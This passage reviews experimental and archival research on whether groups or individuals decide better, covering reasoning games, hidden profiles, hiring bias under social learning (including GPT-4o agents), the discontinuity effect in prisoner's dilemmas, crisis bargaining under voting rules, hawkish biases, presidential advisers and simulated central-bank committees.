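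Students at Ohio State University played the game many times, alone or in pairs who discussed their choices by instant message. Most ignored the rival at first, but the pairs learned faster. By the second stage of the sessions for experienced players, pairs running efficient firms chose an output above 4 in 88.4% of cases. The truth-wins standard was 70.6%, which implies about 46% for individuals. However, the pairs had more to gain from choosing high, because their rivals distinguished better between high and low output. Cooper and Kagel estimated that with the individuals' incentives the pairs would have managed 63.4%, which is not significantly below the standard. This comparison therefore shows the pairs matching the standard but not exceeding it. In an easier version, where inefficient firms could profit by imitating efficient ones, pairs beat individuals by 12.5 percentage points at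 first and by 4.8 later, but fell short of the standard.

The most impressive result came when players who had learned the easier version switched to the harder one. Individuals with this experience did worse than beginners, apparently because they kept using a lesson that no longer applied. Pairs with the same experience did better than beginners and exceeded the truth-wins standard in the first two of the three stages after the switch, even after the adjustment for incentives.

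The pairs' messages suggest why. In the harder game, 29% of new pairs that had played strategically for the first time failed to do so at the next opportunity. Only one of the fifteen pairs that had discussed what the rival would infer from their choice failed in this way. The solution may also need more than one insight. If it takes two, and each player has a 50% chance of finding each, an individual will find both 25% of the time. The truth-wins formula gives a pair a 44% chance, but it assumes that one player must find both. If the players can combine their insights, the chance is 56%.

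That kind of exchange requires conversation. In Cooper and Kagel's follow-up, *A failure to communicate*, each player received one-way advice from another person. Two people had thought about the problem, as in a pair, but they could not discuss it, and the players fell well short of the truth-wins standard. Many advisers who played well did not recommend the same play to others, and many players ignored good advice. A ruler who only reads memoranda may therefore lose much of the benefit of having able advisers.

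Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found that groups had a similar advantage in learning to play the guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. But if they all work this out, the best guess is 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0. Kugler and colleagues report that groups and individuals made similar first guesses, but groups moved towards 0 faster over the next three rounds. When groups played against individuals, the groups earned more.

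### Better at getting what the group wants

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, concluded from economic experiments that groups come closer than individuals to the predictions of standard game theory. Kugler and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. In standard game theory, players calculate well and care only about their own payoffs, and groups fit both assumptions better than individuals do.

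In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other side refuses, neither gets anything. In the suggested further reading that accompanies their review, Charness and Sutter report that groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more of the money than individuals did. The groups might have been greedier, or they might have judged better how little the other side would accept.

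In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse, so the giver has no reaction to anticipate, and giving less can only reflect a preference for keeping more. Groups of three gave almost 40% less than individuals. But in an earlier experiment, pairs gave about as much as individuals, and the more generous partner had more influence. Kugler and colleagues point out that the pairs talked face to face and had to collect their payment at the front of the room, whereas the groups of three communicated by computer. Anonymity may have made it easier for the groups of three to be selfish.

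Groups are also less trusting than individuals. In the trust game, one side can send money to the other, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Kugler and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of three sent less than individuals and expected less back. They also found that groups cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma.

There are exceptions. In some experimental auctions, groups were more likely than individuals to overbid, which is competitive but not rational. When both sides benefit from coordinating their choices, groups coordinate better than individuals, and everyone earns more.

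Reasoning well helps a ruling group achieve its aims, whatever they are, but does not necessarily make it kinder. A junta that is better at anticipating its opponents may avoid a war that neither side wants. It may also be better at dividing the opposition, or at judging how much repression people will tolerate.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups often fail when the right answer depends on combining what different members know. In a hidden profile, members can identify the best option only if they share facts that only one of them knows. Suppose three ministers are choosing a general, and every fact in the table counts equally in a candidate's favour.

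| | Minister 1 | Minister 2 | Minister 3 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General A | Knows the terrain | Won a similar campaign | Has the allies' trust | Three advantages |
| General B | Popular with the troops; ready to leave | Popular with the troops; ready to leave | Popular with the troops; ready to leave | Two advantages |
| Better choice on these facts | B | B | B | A |

Each minister knows two points in favour of B and only one in favour of A. If they vote, they will choose B unanimously, and each will see the others' agreement as confirmation.

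In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president. One candidate was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose him. When the experimenters divided the information about his good qualities among the members, only 18% of groups chose him, although each group still had all the information between them.

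Discussion did not solve the problem because members mostly discuss what they all know already. Part of the reason is chance. If each minister has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact known to all three will come up 66% of the time, and a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. The same arithmetic helps groups solve puzzles, but here it favors facts that everyone already knows. Kugler and colleagues add that groups treat shared information as more important, and regard members as more competent when they mention things the others already know.

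In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when its advantages were hidden in this way than when everyone had full information. Teams of AI agents have similar difficulty using what their members know. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), which included the student president task, the teams did worse than their best member whether one agent or several had the relevant expertise.

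### Reasons that are easy to state

A group can also be too easily persuaded by a reason that sounds good. Suppose a committee is choosing between an experienced candidate and one with better test scores. Adding a third candidate who is slightly worse than the experienced one in every respect tends to make the experienced one look better, even though it should not affect the choice between the first two. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. Kugler and colleagues cite an experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li on imaginary hiring decisions, in which the decoy influenced groups more than individuals.

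One possible explanation is that "she beats him on everything" is an easy argument to make in a meeting, even though it doesn't compare her with the other serious candidate. Investment clubs seem to have a similar weakness. Kugler and colleagues report that clubs have a stronger preference than individual investors for shares with a good story behind them, although such stories do not improve returns.

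### Learning from one another's luck

Groups can develop an arbitrary preference even when their members share all their information and reason correctly. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) studied networks of ten hiring managers. In each round, every manager hired from one of ten groups of candidates and learned whether the hire succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's.

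Gao and Bai first tested simulated managers who updated their beliefs by the laws of probability, then the language model GPT-4o, and finally people recruited online. Sharing results helped all three when one group of candidates was best. When all the groups were equally good, sharing didn't help and made hiring more concentrated.

| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing when one group was best | Hiring with sharing when all groups were equal |
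|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rational learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | A few groups got over half the jobs, and some got under 1% |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | One group got about 80% of the jobs |
| 2,000 people | 50 | 17.0% | In over 78% of trials, one group got more than half the final-round jobs |

The bias begins by chance, when the first few hires from one group happen to succeed. Every manager sees this and starts hiring from that group. They then learn little more about the other groups, so nothing corrects the first impression. Isolated managers see different early results, so their preferences roughly cancel out. A later version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, found the same two effects among hiring professionals.

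The benefit may be less dependable for AI systems than the table suggests. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) tested newer language models on a similar problem and found that agents that learned from one another did not reliably outperform agents working alone, even when the researchers forced them to explore independently first. Gao and Bai had given GPT-4o ready-made summaries of the evidence, which may have made other agents' results easier to use.

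The managers in these experiments exchanged information but decided separately, so they resembled a network of provincial governors more than a cabinet. When all the options are equally good, the managers also lose nothing by settling on one of them. This harms the candidates they stop considering, who have no chance to prove them wrong. Gao and Bai found that this bias shrank but did not disappear under strategies that made the managers explore more.

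## Experiments on rivalry: groups compete harder than individuals

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by competing, but both do badly if both compete. Groups playing this game usually compete more than individuals do, a difference psychologists call the discontinuity effect. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) used the following payoffs, in credits that students could exchange for a reward.

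| | Side B cooperates | Side B competes |
|---|---|---|
| Side A cooperates | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| Side A competes | A gets 80, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by competing. But this reduces B's earnings by 40, so if both compete, each ends up with 40 instead of 60. Two states deciding whether to build more missiles face the same problem if each wants an advantage but both would be better off saving the money.

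### The standard experiment

Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues at the University of North Carolina ran most of their experiments in a suite of rooms. Each group, usually of three students, studied the payoffs and discussed what to do in its own room. Representatives of the two groups could then talk in a central room before each group made a joint choice. For comparison, single students used the same rooms and chose for themselves. Each member of a group stood to earn as much as an individual would for the same outcome, so higher earnings per person do not explain why groups competed harder.

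How often groups and individuals compete depends on the procedure. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015), 236 women at the University of Southampton talked by video with someone on the other side of the laboratory before choosing. When the women expected to discuss their choices afterwards with the people on their own side, those in groups competed 50% of the time and those playing as individuals 14%. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, where nobody talked, groups competed 69% of the time and individuals 43% for the payoffs in the table.

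Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons from 48 experiments and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The gap was larger when members decided jointly instead of separately, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was also larger against opponents who always cooperated than against opponents who copied the player's own moves. This suggests that groups compete for reasons besides self-defense, since an opponent who always cooperates gives them little to fear.

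The gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals was also larger when the two sides could talk freely. Kugler and colleagues explain that talking greatly reduces competition between individuals but reduces it less between groups, because groups are less inclined to believe each other's promises.

The effect has also appeared in Japan and the Netherlands, and in diaries of people's everyday dealings. Wildschut and Insko published their replication recently, but they ran it before psychologists commonly registered their plans in advance. It had 398 participants, more than all but one of the experiments in the 2003 review. Across all versions of the game, 74% of group members and 63% of individuals competed, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.042).

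### Fear, greed and cover

A side may compete because it fears that the other side will, or because it hopes to exploit the other side's cooperation. Both motives favour competing in the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers cannot tell from a player's choice which one is at work. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment by Garza, Becker and Kugler that used two other games to separate the motives. In the Stag Hunt, each side does best if both cooperate, so the only reason to compete is fear that the other side will. In Chicken, mutual competition is the worst outcome for both, so fear leads a player to give way, and the only reason to compete is the hope of exploiting the other side. Groups competed more than individuals in both games, by similar margins. The gap was larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where the two motives combine.

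Fear does not seem to be necessary for groups to compete harder than individuals. When the two sides had equal power in Wildschut and Insko's experiment, group members expected no worse of their opponents than individuals did, but still competed much more often. A wish to earn more than the other side was the motive that best matched the pattern of choices. This evidence is only suggestive, because the students gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying what they had done.

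Individuals can be greedy too, so greed explains the gap only if groups act on it more readily. The usual explanation for why they would is that members support one another. A student who would be ashamed to cheat a stranger for his own benefit can propose it as a service to his group, and the others may agree. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther recorded the discussions of 14 groups of three playing a prisoner's dilemma. In 13 of the groups, the members accepted every proposal to compete for a higher payoff. They may have agreed partly through the same process by which groups solve puzzles, because a member who notices that competing always pays more can easily prove it to the others.

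Voting cannot explain the result. Individuals in that experiment competed 22% of the time, while groups competed 68% of the time. If groups had followed the majority of three such individuals, they would have competed only 12% of the time. Even if one competitive member had always been enough to make the group compete, the rate would have been 53%. Discussion or distrust must have raised it further, and because the same opponents met for ten rounds, retaliation could have magnified a smaller initial difference.

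A joint choice may also shield each member from blame, since the other side cannot tell who voted to exploit it. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995) tested this in *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* by varying whether the other group would learn how each member had voted. Exposing the votes reduced the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals.

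Being seen by one's own side has the opposite effect. When women in the 2015 experiment expected their choices to stay private, those in groups competed 26% of the time instead of 50%, and no longer differed significantly from individuals. Those in groups had also been much more likely than individuals to think their own side wanted them to compete. So members may compete partly to please their colleagues, and secrecy can encourage or discourage aggression, depending on whom the choices are hidden from.

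### Making groups more cooperative

A side that will meet its opponent again has to consider retaliation. *War and Peace* (Cohen and Insko, 2008) summarises three experiments that made this prospect more prominent.

| Change to the game | Groups cooperating without it | Groups cooperating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups expect several rounds instead of one | 44% | 72% |
| Groups take turns to choose first instead of choosing at the same time | 45% | 76% |
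| The opponent cooperates first, then copies the group's last choice | 72% | 92% |

Every group in the first experiment played only one round, so expecting more rounds was enough to change its choice. The groups that thought most abstractly and trusted their opponents cooperated 93% of the time when they expected several rounds, while groups that thought abstractly but distrusted their opponents cooperated only 10% of the time. The researchers measured trust rather than assigning it, so some groups may have expected cooperation because they already intended to cooperate.

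*Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences* tested a more direct method, asking players to predict how their first choice would affect their opponent's second. This made groups less competitive. A chairman could easily ask a cabinet the same question.

Changing the payoffs also reduces competition between groups. Groups respond strongly to how much they can gain at the other side's expense, and Cohen and Insko report that groups cooperate more in games where both sides can do best by coordinating.

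Retaliation is a risky way to keep the peace, because copying an opponent's last move also prolongs conflict. Cohen and Insko point to the Thirty Years War and the Troubles in Northern Ireland, where the two sides retaliated against each other for many years.

### Teams that learn to cooperate

Most of the psychologists' participants met one opponent, so they had little chance to learn from experience. Economists have people play the whole game repeatedly against different opponents. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared 58 teams of two with 104 individuals at Ohio State University. After each round there was a 90% chance of another round against the same opponent, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. Each side earned 105 points a round if both cooperated and 75 if both competed. If only one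 side competed, it earned 175 and the other earned 5.

Suppose the opponent will cooperate until the first betrayal and compete from then on. Cooperating throughout earns 1,050 points on average. Competing from the start earns 175 in the first round and about 675 afterwards, for a total of about 850. Against such an opponent, the immediate gain from betrayal is smaller than the loss from ending cooperation.

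Cooperation was rare in the early matches, and teams cooperated slightly less than individuals. But teams learned faster and cooperated significantly more in later matches. Their messages showed that they had competed at first mainly out of fear. After long discussions, many tried cooperating for a few rounds, hoping the other team would follow. Teams that switched to cooperation rarely went back.

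When teammates disagreed about whether to change what they were doing, the team carried on as before 87% of the time. This made cooperation more stable, but a council with the same habit might be slow to abandon a hostile policy.

Cooper and Kagel also tested pairs in which one person made every decision and the other could only watch. These pairs behaved much like individuals, so having a partner without discussion or joint decisions was not enough to produce the teams' results.

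Teams do not always need time to learn to cooperate. Cooper and Kagel cite an experiment by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui in which both individuals and teams of three cooperated 80–90% of the time in a repeated game that strongly favoured cooperation. In Kagel (2018), *Cooperation through communication*, opponents could talk freely before a game with a fixed number of rounds. Teams of two and individuals both cooperated 95–100% of the time in the first round. Opponents talked mostly about how much both sides could earn by cooperating, and seldom about punishment.

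Repetition does not always remove the gap, however. The groups in Gong and colleagues' experiment played several ten-round matches and still competed about three times as often as individuals. The groups had three members instead of two and knew when each match would end, but the experiment cannot show whether either difference mattered.

### When the losses are uncertain

Gong and colleagues also tested a version in which cooperation reduced risk. Each side could pay 45 units for protection that also partly protected the other side. The average losses in this version equalled the certain losses in the other.

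| Choices | Certain losses | Uncertain losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 45 each | 45 each, for certain |
| Only one invests | 65 for the investor, 40 for the other | Investor pays 45 and has a 20% chance of losing 100 more; the other has a 40% chance of losing 100 |
| Neither invests | 52 each | 52% chance each of losing 100 |

When losses were certain, groups invested 32% of the time and individuals 78%. When losses were uncertain, groups invested 52% of the time and individuals 22%. Polarization explains neither result, because in both versions the groups moved away from the choice most individuals made.

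Gong and colleagues suggest that members do not want to be blamed for a gamble that goes badly, and also feel pressure to be nice when it is unclear which choice is smarter. They did not test these explanations separately. The recordings fit with caution, since 11 of the 30 groups recorded in the uncertain version at least once turned down a proposal not to invest, most often because members wanted a safer choice. However, cooperation was the safe option in this game. A war cabinet whose members want to avoid blame could lean towards an attack if they think that waiting is the bigger gamble.

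### Two ruling groups facing each other

These experiments give some reason to expect that two councils would cheat each other more than two private individuals would, if they met only once, saw a clear gain from cheating and had no reason to fear retaliation. But states rarely deal with each other only once, and the tendency of groups to cheat more than individuals is much less consistent in long relationships.

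A single ruler may also not behave like an individual in the laboratory, who plays only for himself, because a ruler leads a group even if he decides alone. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who had to answer to their groups were more competitive than individuals. Replacing a council with one ruler might therefore do little to promote peace if he depends on supporters who want him to be tough.

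A ruler's power may matter more than whether he rules alone or in a group. When Wildschut and Insko gave both sides equal power, 43% of individuals competed. When they gave one side twice as much control over the other's earnings, 84% of individuals on the stronger side competed, almost the same as the 87% of group members.

The evidence is mixed on how competitive a single ruler and a council would be when they face each other. Wildschut, Insko and Pinter (2007), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, found that encounters between an individual and a group were less competitive than those between two groups but more competitive than those between two individuals. Kugler and colleagues cite two other experiments that did not find this pattern. Adding a third state may not narrow the gap between groups and individuals, since Insko, Schopler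 and colleagues (1994) found that it was just as large when three sides played.

The students had almost nothing to lose. Everyone in the 2015 experiment received £1 whatever they chose, although they did not know this beforehand. Like the lottery experiments, these games leave out the uncertainty rulers face and the harm rulers' choices do to outsiders. Rulers may also have officials who profit from a rivalry.

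The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model for the most dangerous confrontations. In the table at the start, a side that expects its opponent to compete does better by competing too. In a nuclear crisis, as in the game of Chicken, mutual attack would be worse for both sides than giving way, so fear should make both sides more restrained. When students played Chicken, groups still competed more than individuals, but none of the students faced a loss that could outweigh everything they hoped to win.

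## Foreign-policy experiments and records of presidential advisers

Students who play for credits or a few pounds are in a very different position from a war cabinet. Political scientists have tried to study more realistic decisions by giving groups problems that resemble international crises, and by reading the records of what advisers told American presidents. The closer the evidence is to real decisions, the less control researchers have over the conditions. They can give the same imaginary crisis to hundreds of groups and hundreds of individuals, but they cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis with President Kennedy deciding alone.

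### A crisis between two councils

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book about the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued against treating a government as one rational person. Game theorists who study crises have mostly continued to do so, because it is hard to calculate what a divided council will do. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) offers a way to calculate this and tests it in the laboratory.

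In their game, one country has already threatened another. The threatened country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. It can give in or escalate. If it escalates, the country that made the threat must back down or fight, and it wins a fight only if the threatened country is weak. The payoffs might be as follows.

| Outcome | Threatened country | Country that made the threat |
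|---|---|---|
| Threatened country gives in | −10 | +10 |
| It escalates and the other backs down | +10 | −10 |
| They fight, and the threatened country is strong | +20 | −20 |
| They fight, and the threatened country is weak | −20 | +20 |

A strong country should always escalate. A weak one may want to bluff, but if it always bluffs, its opponent will always fight. In the standard solution for two perfectly rational players, the weak country bluffs a third of the time. A quarter of the countries that escalate are then weak, so the opponent loses 10 on average by fighting, the same as by backing down. The opponent fights two-thirds of the time, which makes bluffing as bad for the weak country as giving in.

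More generally, suppose a concession is worth *a*, the threatened country wins or loses *s* in a fight, and its opponent wins or loses *r*. The weak country bluffs with probability (*r* − *a*)/(*r* + *a*), and the opponent fights with probability 2*a*/(*s* + *a*). Making defeat worse for the weak country therefore does not make it bluff less often but does make its opponent fight less often, which few people would guess.

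Kim and colleagues' alternative, "team equilibrium", assumes that team members want the same thing on average, but that each also likes or dislikes each option a little for private reasons. Members vote for the option they prefer, given how they expect the other side to behave, and a voting rule turns the votes into a decision. In equilibrium, everyone's expectations about the other side are correct.

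They tested two rules with teams of five. Under majority rule, a team escalated or fought if at least three members voted to. Under the other rule, one such vote was enough. If each member of a weak team has a 30% chance of voting to escalate, the team will bluff by escalating 16% of the time under majority rule and 83% of the time when one vote is enough.

With the payoffs in the table, the opponent should back down when a majority-rule team escalates, because only 14% of the teams that escalate under that rule would be weak. If one member's vote is enough to escalate, 45% would be weak, and the opponent should fight. Members of a weak team should anticipate this and vote to escalate less often, but even if each did so only 10% of the time, the team would still bluff 41% of the time.

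In the experiment, the voting rule significantly changed what teams did, as team equilibrium predicted. A model in which weak countries and their opponents tossed a coin fitted the data better than the standard solution. Team equilibrium correctly predicted whether teams would be more or less aggressive than the standard solution predicted in 88% of cases.

Kim and colleagues also ran the game with single players. Teams were more likely than individuals to choose the best response to how their opponents actually behaved, which agrees with the earlier research on reasoning. But the results of games between teams were no closer to the standard solution, because voting rules can distort the result even when the voters are sensible.

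Members voted simultaneously and independently, so the experiment isolates the effect of the voting rule but leaves out the persuasion that takes up most of a real council's time. In an earlier experiment, Kim and Palfrey had five-person teams play the prisoner's dilemma, with and without discussion. Teams cooperated more than individuals when the temptation to compete was fairly weak, which is another exception to the usual finding that groups compete harder.

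### Three biases that favour hawks

Some political scientists think that ordinary errors of judgment make leaders too ready to fight. One such error is taking more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Only 28% of participants chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, 78% chose the gamble. A ruler who is losing a war may similarly risk a new offensive rather than accept certain defeat.

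People are also more likely to see an action as intentional if it does harm. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing but not caring how it will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Leaders who think this way may mistake a navigational error or a stray shell for an attack.

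The third error, reactive devaluation, is to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. During the Cold War, researchers asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. 90% thought the plan was fair or good for the United States when told it was Ronald Reagan's, but only 44% did when told it was Mikhail Gorbachev's. Two governments can therefore fail to agree on peace terms that both would have accepted from a third party.

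All these results come from people answering alone. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested the three biases in three large online group experiments. Some groups decided as equals, and others had a hierarchy, which is closer to a president with advisers. The groups also varied in diversity.

Groups were as susceptible to the biases as individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Joshua Kertzer added in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* that groups may even be more prone than individuals to gamble when facing a loss.

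Voting could produce that increase without any discussion. If random groups of five of Tversky and Kahneman's participants had voted by majority, they would have chosen the gamble 14% of the time when the question was about lives saved and 93% when it was about deaths. The effect of the wording would have grown from 50 percentage points to 79, because the two versions produced clear majorities for opposite options and voting magnifies majorities. But if a bias raises support for an option from 85% to 95%, majority voting shrinks the gap from 10 points to less than 3, since nearly every group chooses that option either way.

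Averaging doesn't help much either when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a border shooting was deliberate, and five ministers put it at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%. Averaging evens out their differences, but the result is 50%, which is still 20 points too high. Brad LeVeck, who worked on the group experiments, and Neil Narang had argued in 2017 that democracies may avoid some wars because more people take part in their decisions and their errors cancel out. Both arguments can be right, because only errors that members don't share cancel out. Shared errors may also explain why diversity did not help. A banker and a trade unionist bring different experience to a cabinet, but they may both distrust an offer from the enemy.

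Groups can have the same bias as individuals and still be less warlike overall, because a bias of this kind is a difference between responses to two versions of a question. If individuals chose to attack 40% of the time in one version and 60% in the other, and groups 20% and 40%, both would have a bias of 20 points, even though the groups chose to attack less often. The result therefore doesn't show whether groups are less likely than individuals to start wars. The lack of a statistically significant reduction in bias also doesn't rule out a small one.

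Kertzer argues that group deliberation would probably not have made Vladimir Putin less willing to gamble once the invasion of Ukraine was going badly. The experiments support this more directly than they answer the broader question in the Harvard Gazette's headline. Whether a committee would have invaded in the first place depends on who was on it and how freely they could speak. Putin did have a council, but three days before the invasion he had its members declare on television, one after another, that they supported recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When the head of foreign intelligence hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Leaders in online experiments do not have that much power over the other members.

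### Would experienced people do better?

Most people who take part in online experiments have never advised a government, so the results may not apply to officials if officials are less prone to these errors. In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave survey experiments to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' choices about risk also depended strongly on the wording, and they were *more* inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a policy because of what it had already cost. In 2021 Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public, and found that the two groups responded much more alike than political scientists tended to assume.

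Officials and students can have different preferences even if the same wording sways both. Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz reported in 2006 that students and military officers made noticeably different choices when they faced the same terrorist threat. If most students opposed a strike and most officers favoured one, majority voting and polarization could both widen the gap. An experiment on students alone could then find a shift toward caution where officers would have shifted toward risk.

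In the late 1970s, Andrew Semmel and Dean Minix presented imaginary foreign-policy crises to army officers, officer cadets and students. Comparing these three groups has an advantage over the choice-dilemma research, in which students advised an imaginary engineer about his career. Even with professional participants, however, such an exercise is not fully realistic, because an officer knows that nobody will die and does not have to contradict a superior who controls his next promotion.

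### What presidents heard from their advisers

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected archival records of 2,685 meetings from 1947 to 1988 in which American presidents discussed real crises with their advisers. The collection includes every available record of the National Security Council, the president's formal committee on foreign and military policy, but 1,894 of the meetings were informal. The researchers separated the transcripts by speaker and identified more than 2,500 decisions, including Kennedy's decision to blockade Soviet ships during the Cuban missile crisis and Reagan's decision to engage with Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit.

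Researchers have compared three accounts of how presidents and their advisers make foreign-policy decisions. In the first, nobody's personal views matter much, because the international situation leaves the government little choice or because a group's decisions are too complicated to predict from its members. In the second, the president's views decide the matter. He appoints the advisers, chooses whom to invite, and can ignore anyone he disagrees with. Lyndon Johnson, for instance, shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. In the third, presidents need help with hard problems, and the advisers' inclinations affect the help they give.

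To test the third account, Jost and colleagues needed to know how hawkish each adviser was before he spoke. Few advisers had filled in a questionnaire about this, so the researchers collected information on the backgrounds and careers of all 1,134 people in the meetings and used machine learning to estimate their hawkishness from it. This avoids the circular argument of calling an adviser a hawk because he recommended bombing, then using his hawkishness to explain the recommendation.

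Jost and colleagues found that hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and that the departments they represented did not fully explain this. Presidents were also more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own hawkishness. The researchers call the effect of advisers' hawkishness "large and systematic".

A biography is a rough guide to someone's opinions. Dwight Eisenhower, a five-star general, declined as president to send American forces to rescue the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. But if the errors in inferring advisers' views from their biographies are random, they should make the link between hawkish advisers and conflict look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to have created it.

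A bigger difficulty is establishing whether hawkish advisers cause hawkish decisions. A president who has already decided to bomb may invite the generals to discuss targets, and the record will then show hawkish advisers meeting before a hawkish decision. Jost and colleagues examined several ways this kind of selection could mislead them, and found that presidents did not simply appoint and invite people who shared their views. That makes selection a less likely explanation, though only an experiment that randomly assigned advisers to presidents could rule it out.

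The records also cannot show whether groups made presidents more extreme than they would have been alone, because they don't include a president's private first choice to compare with the decision. More hawks could lead to more conflict through averaging, voting or polarization, each of which would produce a different pattern. If a council of five averages its members' views, each dove replaced by a hawk should raise the chance of conflict by about the same amount, but if it follows its majority, the third hawk should raise it far more than the first or the fifth.

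Even so, the study answers an objection to the experiments on groups of equals. If presidents simply did what they already wanted, research on groups would be of little use for understanding governments with a single leader. The records suggest that the research does apply to such governments, and that advisers can push a president either way. He is likely to act with more restraint than his views suggest if he is a hawk among doves, and with less if he is a dove among hawks.

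### When the leader knows less than the advisers

Advisers' influence on a leader may depend on how much he knows. Elizabeth Saunders, in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), argued that a president cannot make up for his own inexperience by appointing experts. An experienced leader can spot gaps in a plan, and advisers who expect him to do so will prepare more carefully. An inexperienced leader has to delegate more and is less able to check the result. His advisers' experience may then make matters worse, because it gives them confidence and authority that nobody in the room can challenge.

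Her main comparison is between the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when several of the same people advised the president. Dick Cheney was secretary of defense in the first and vice president in the second. Colin Powell went from chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to secretary of state, and Paul Wolfowitz held senior Pentagon posts both times. But the first President Bush had been vice president, director of the CIA, ambassador to the United Nations and envoy to China, while his son had been governor of Texas. The father stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait, while the son invaded Iraq itself with poor preparation for what would follow.

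Few pairs of wars share so many advisers under different leaders, which makes this a better comparison than most. But much else changed. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had made Americans far more afraid of future threats, and the second war had a more ambitious aim. Some of the advisers were also different. Brent Scowcroft, the father's national security adviser, publicly opposed the second war from outside the government.

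Jost and colleagues' records end in 1988, before either war, but they cover presidents whose foreign-policy experience varied widely. If Saunders is right, hawkish advisers should have influenced the inexperienced presidents more than the experienced ones. The advisers' influence should also vary by subject under the same president, since a president who knows a lot about one region or weapon may know very little about another.

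## Central bank committees, betting pools, fund managers and judges

Presidents face few grave crises, and no two are alike, but other groups make the same kind of decision over and over. Central banks set interest rates several times a year, fund managers trade shares all the time, and American appeals judges decide thousands of cases in groups of three.

The results suggest that groups with mixed views and clear feedback on their decisions become more moderate, while like-minded groups deciding contested questions of value polarize. This may be because people who disagree bring one another new arguments, and because feedback exposes bad ones. But central banks and courts differ in so many ways that the pattern could have other causes.

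### Students running an economy

Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, left him thinking that committees compromise and are slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan tested this in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2000) by having 20 groups of five Princeton students set the interest rate for a simulated economy.

Unemployment began near 5% and inflation near 2%, and the students had to keep them there for 20 quarters. At some point in the first ten quarters, a lasting change in demand pushed unemployment up or down by 0.3 percentage points. The students had to spot it among random fluctuations of up to 0.25 points. They knew that a higher interest rate lowers inflation and raises unemployment after a delay, but not how long the delay would be. If they did nothing, the economy slowly drifted away from its targets.

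Each quarter's score started at 100 and lost a point for every tenth of a percentage point by which unemployment or inflation missed its target. With unemployment at 5.5% and inflation at 2.7%, the score was 88. Players also lost ten points each time they changed the interest rate, to discourage frequent changes. Everyone played ten games alone, then ten in the group, then ten more alone and ten in the group, and earned money according to the scores.

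Two later experiments used similar games. *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) tested students at the London School of Economics, and *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) tested students at Berkeley.

| Experiment | Committees | Average score alone | Average score as a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 20 of five | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| London | 34 of five | 41 | 68 |
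| Berkeley | 21 of four, 21 of eight | 81.1 | 86.6 |

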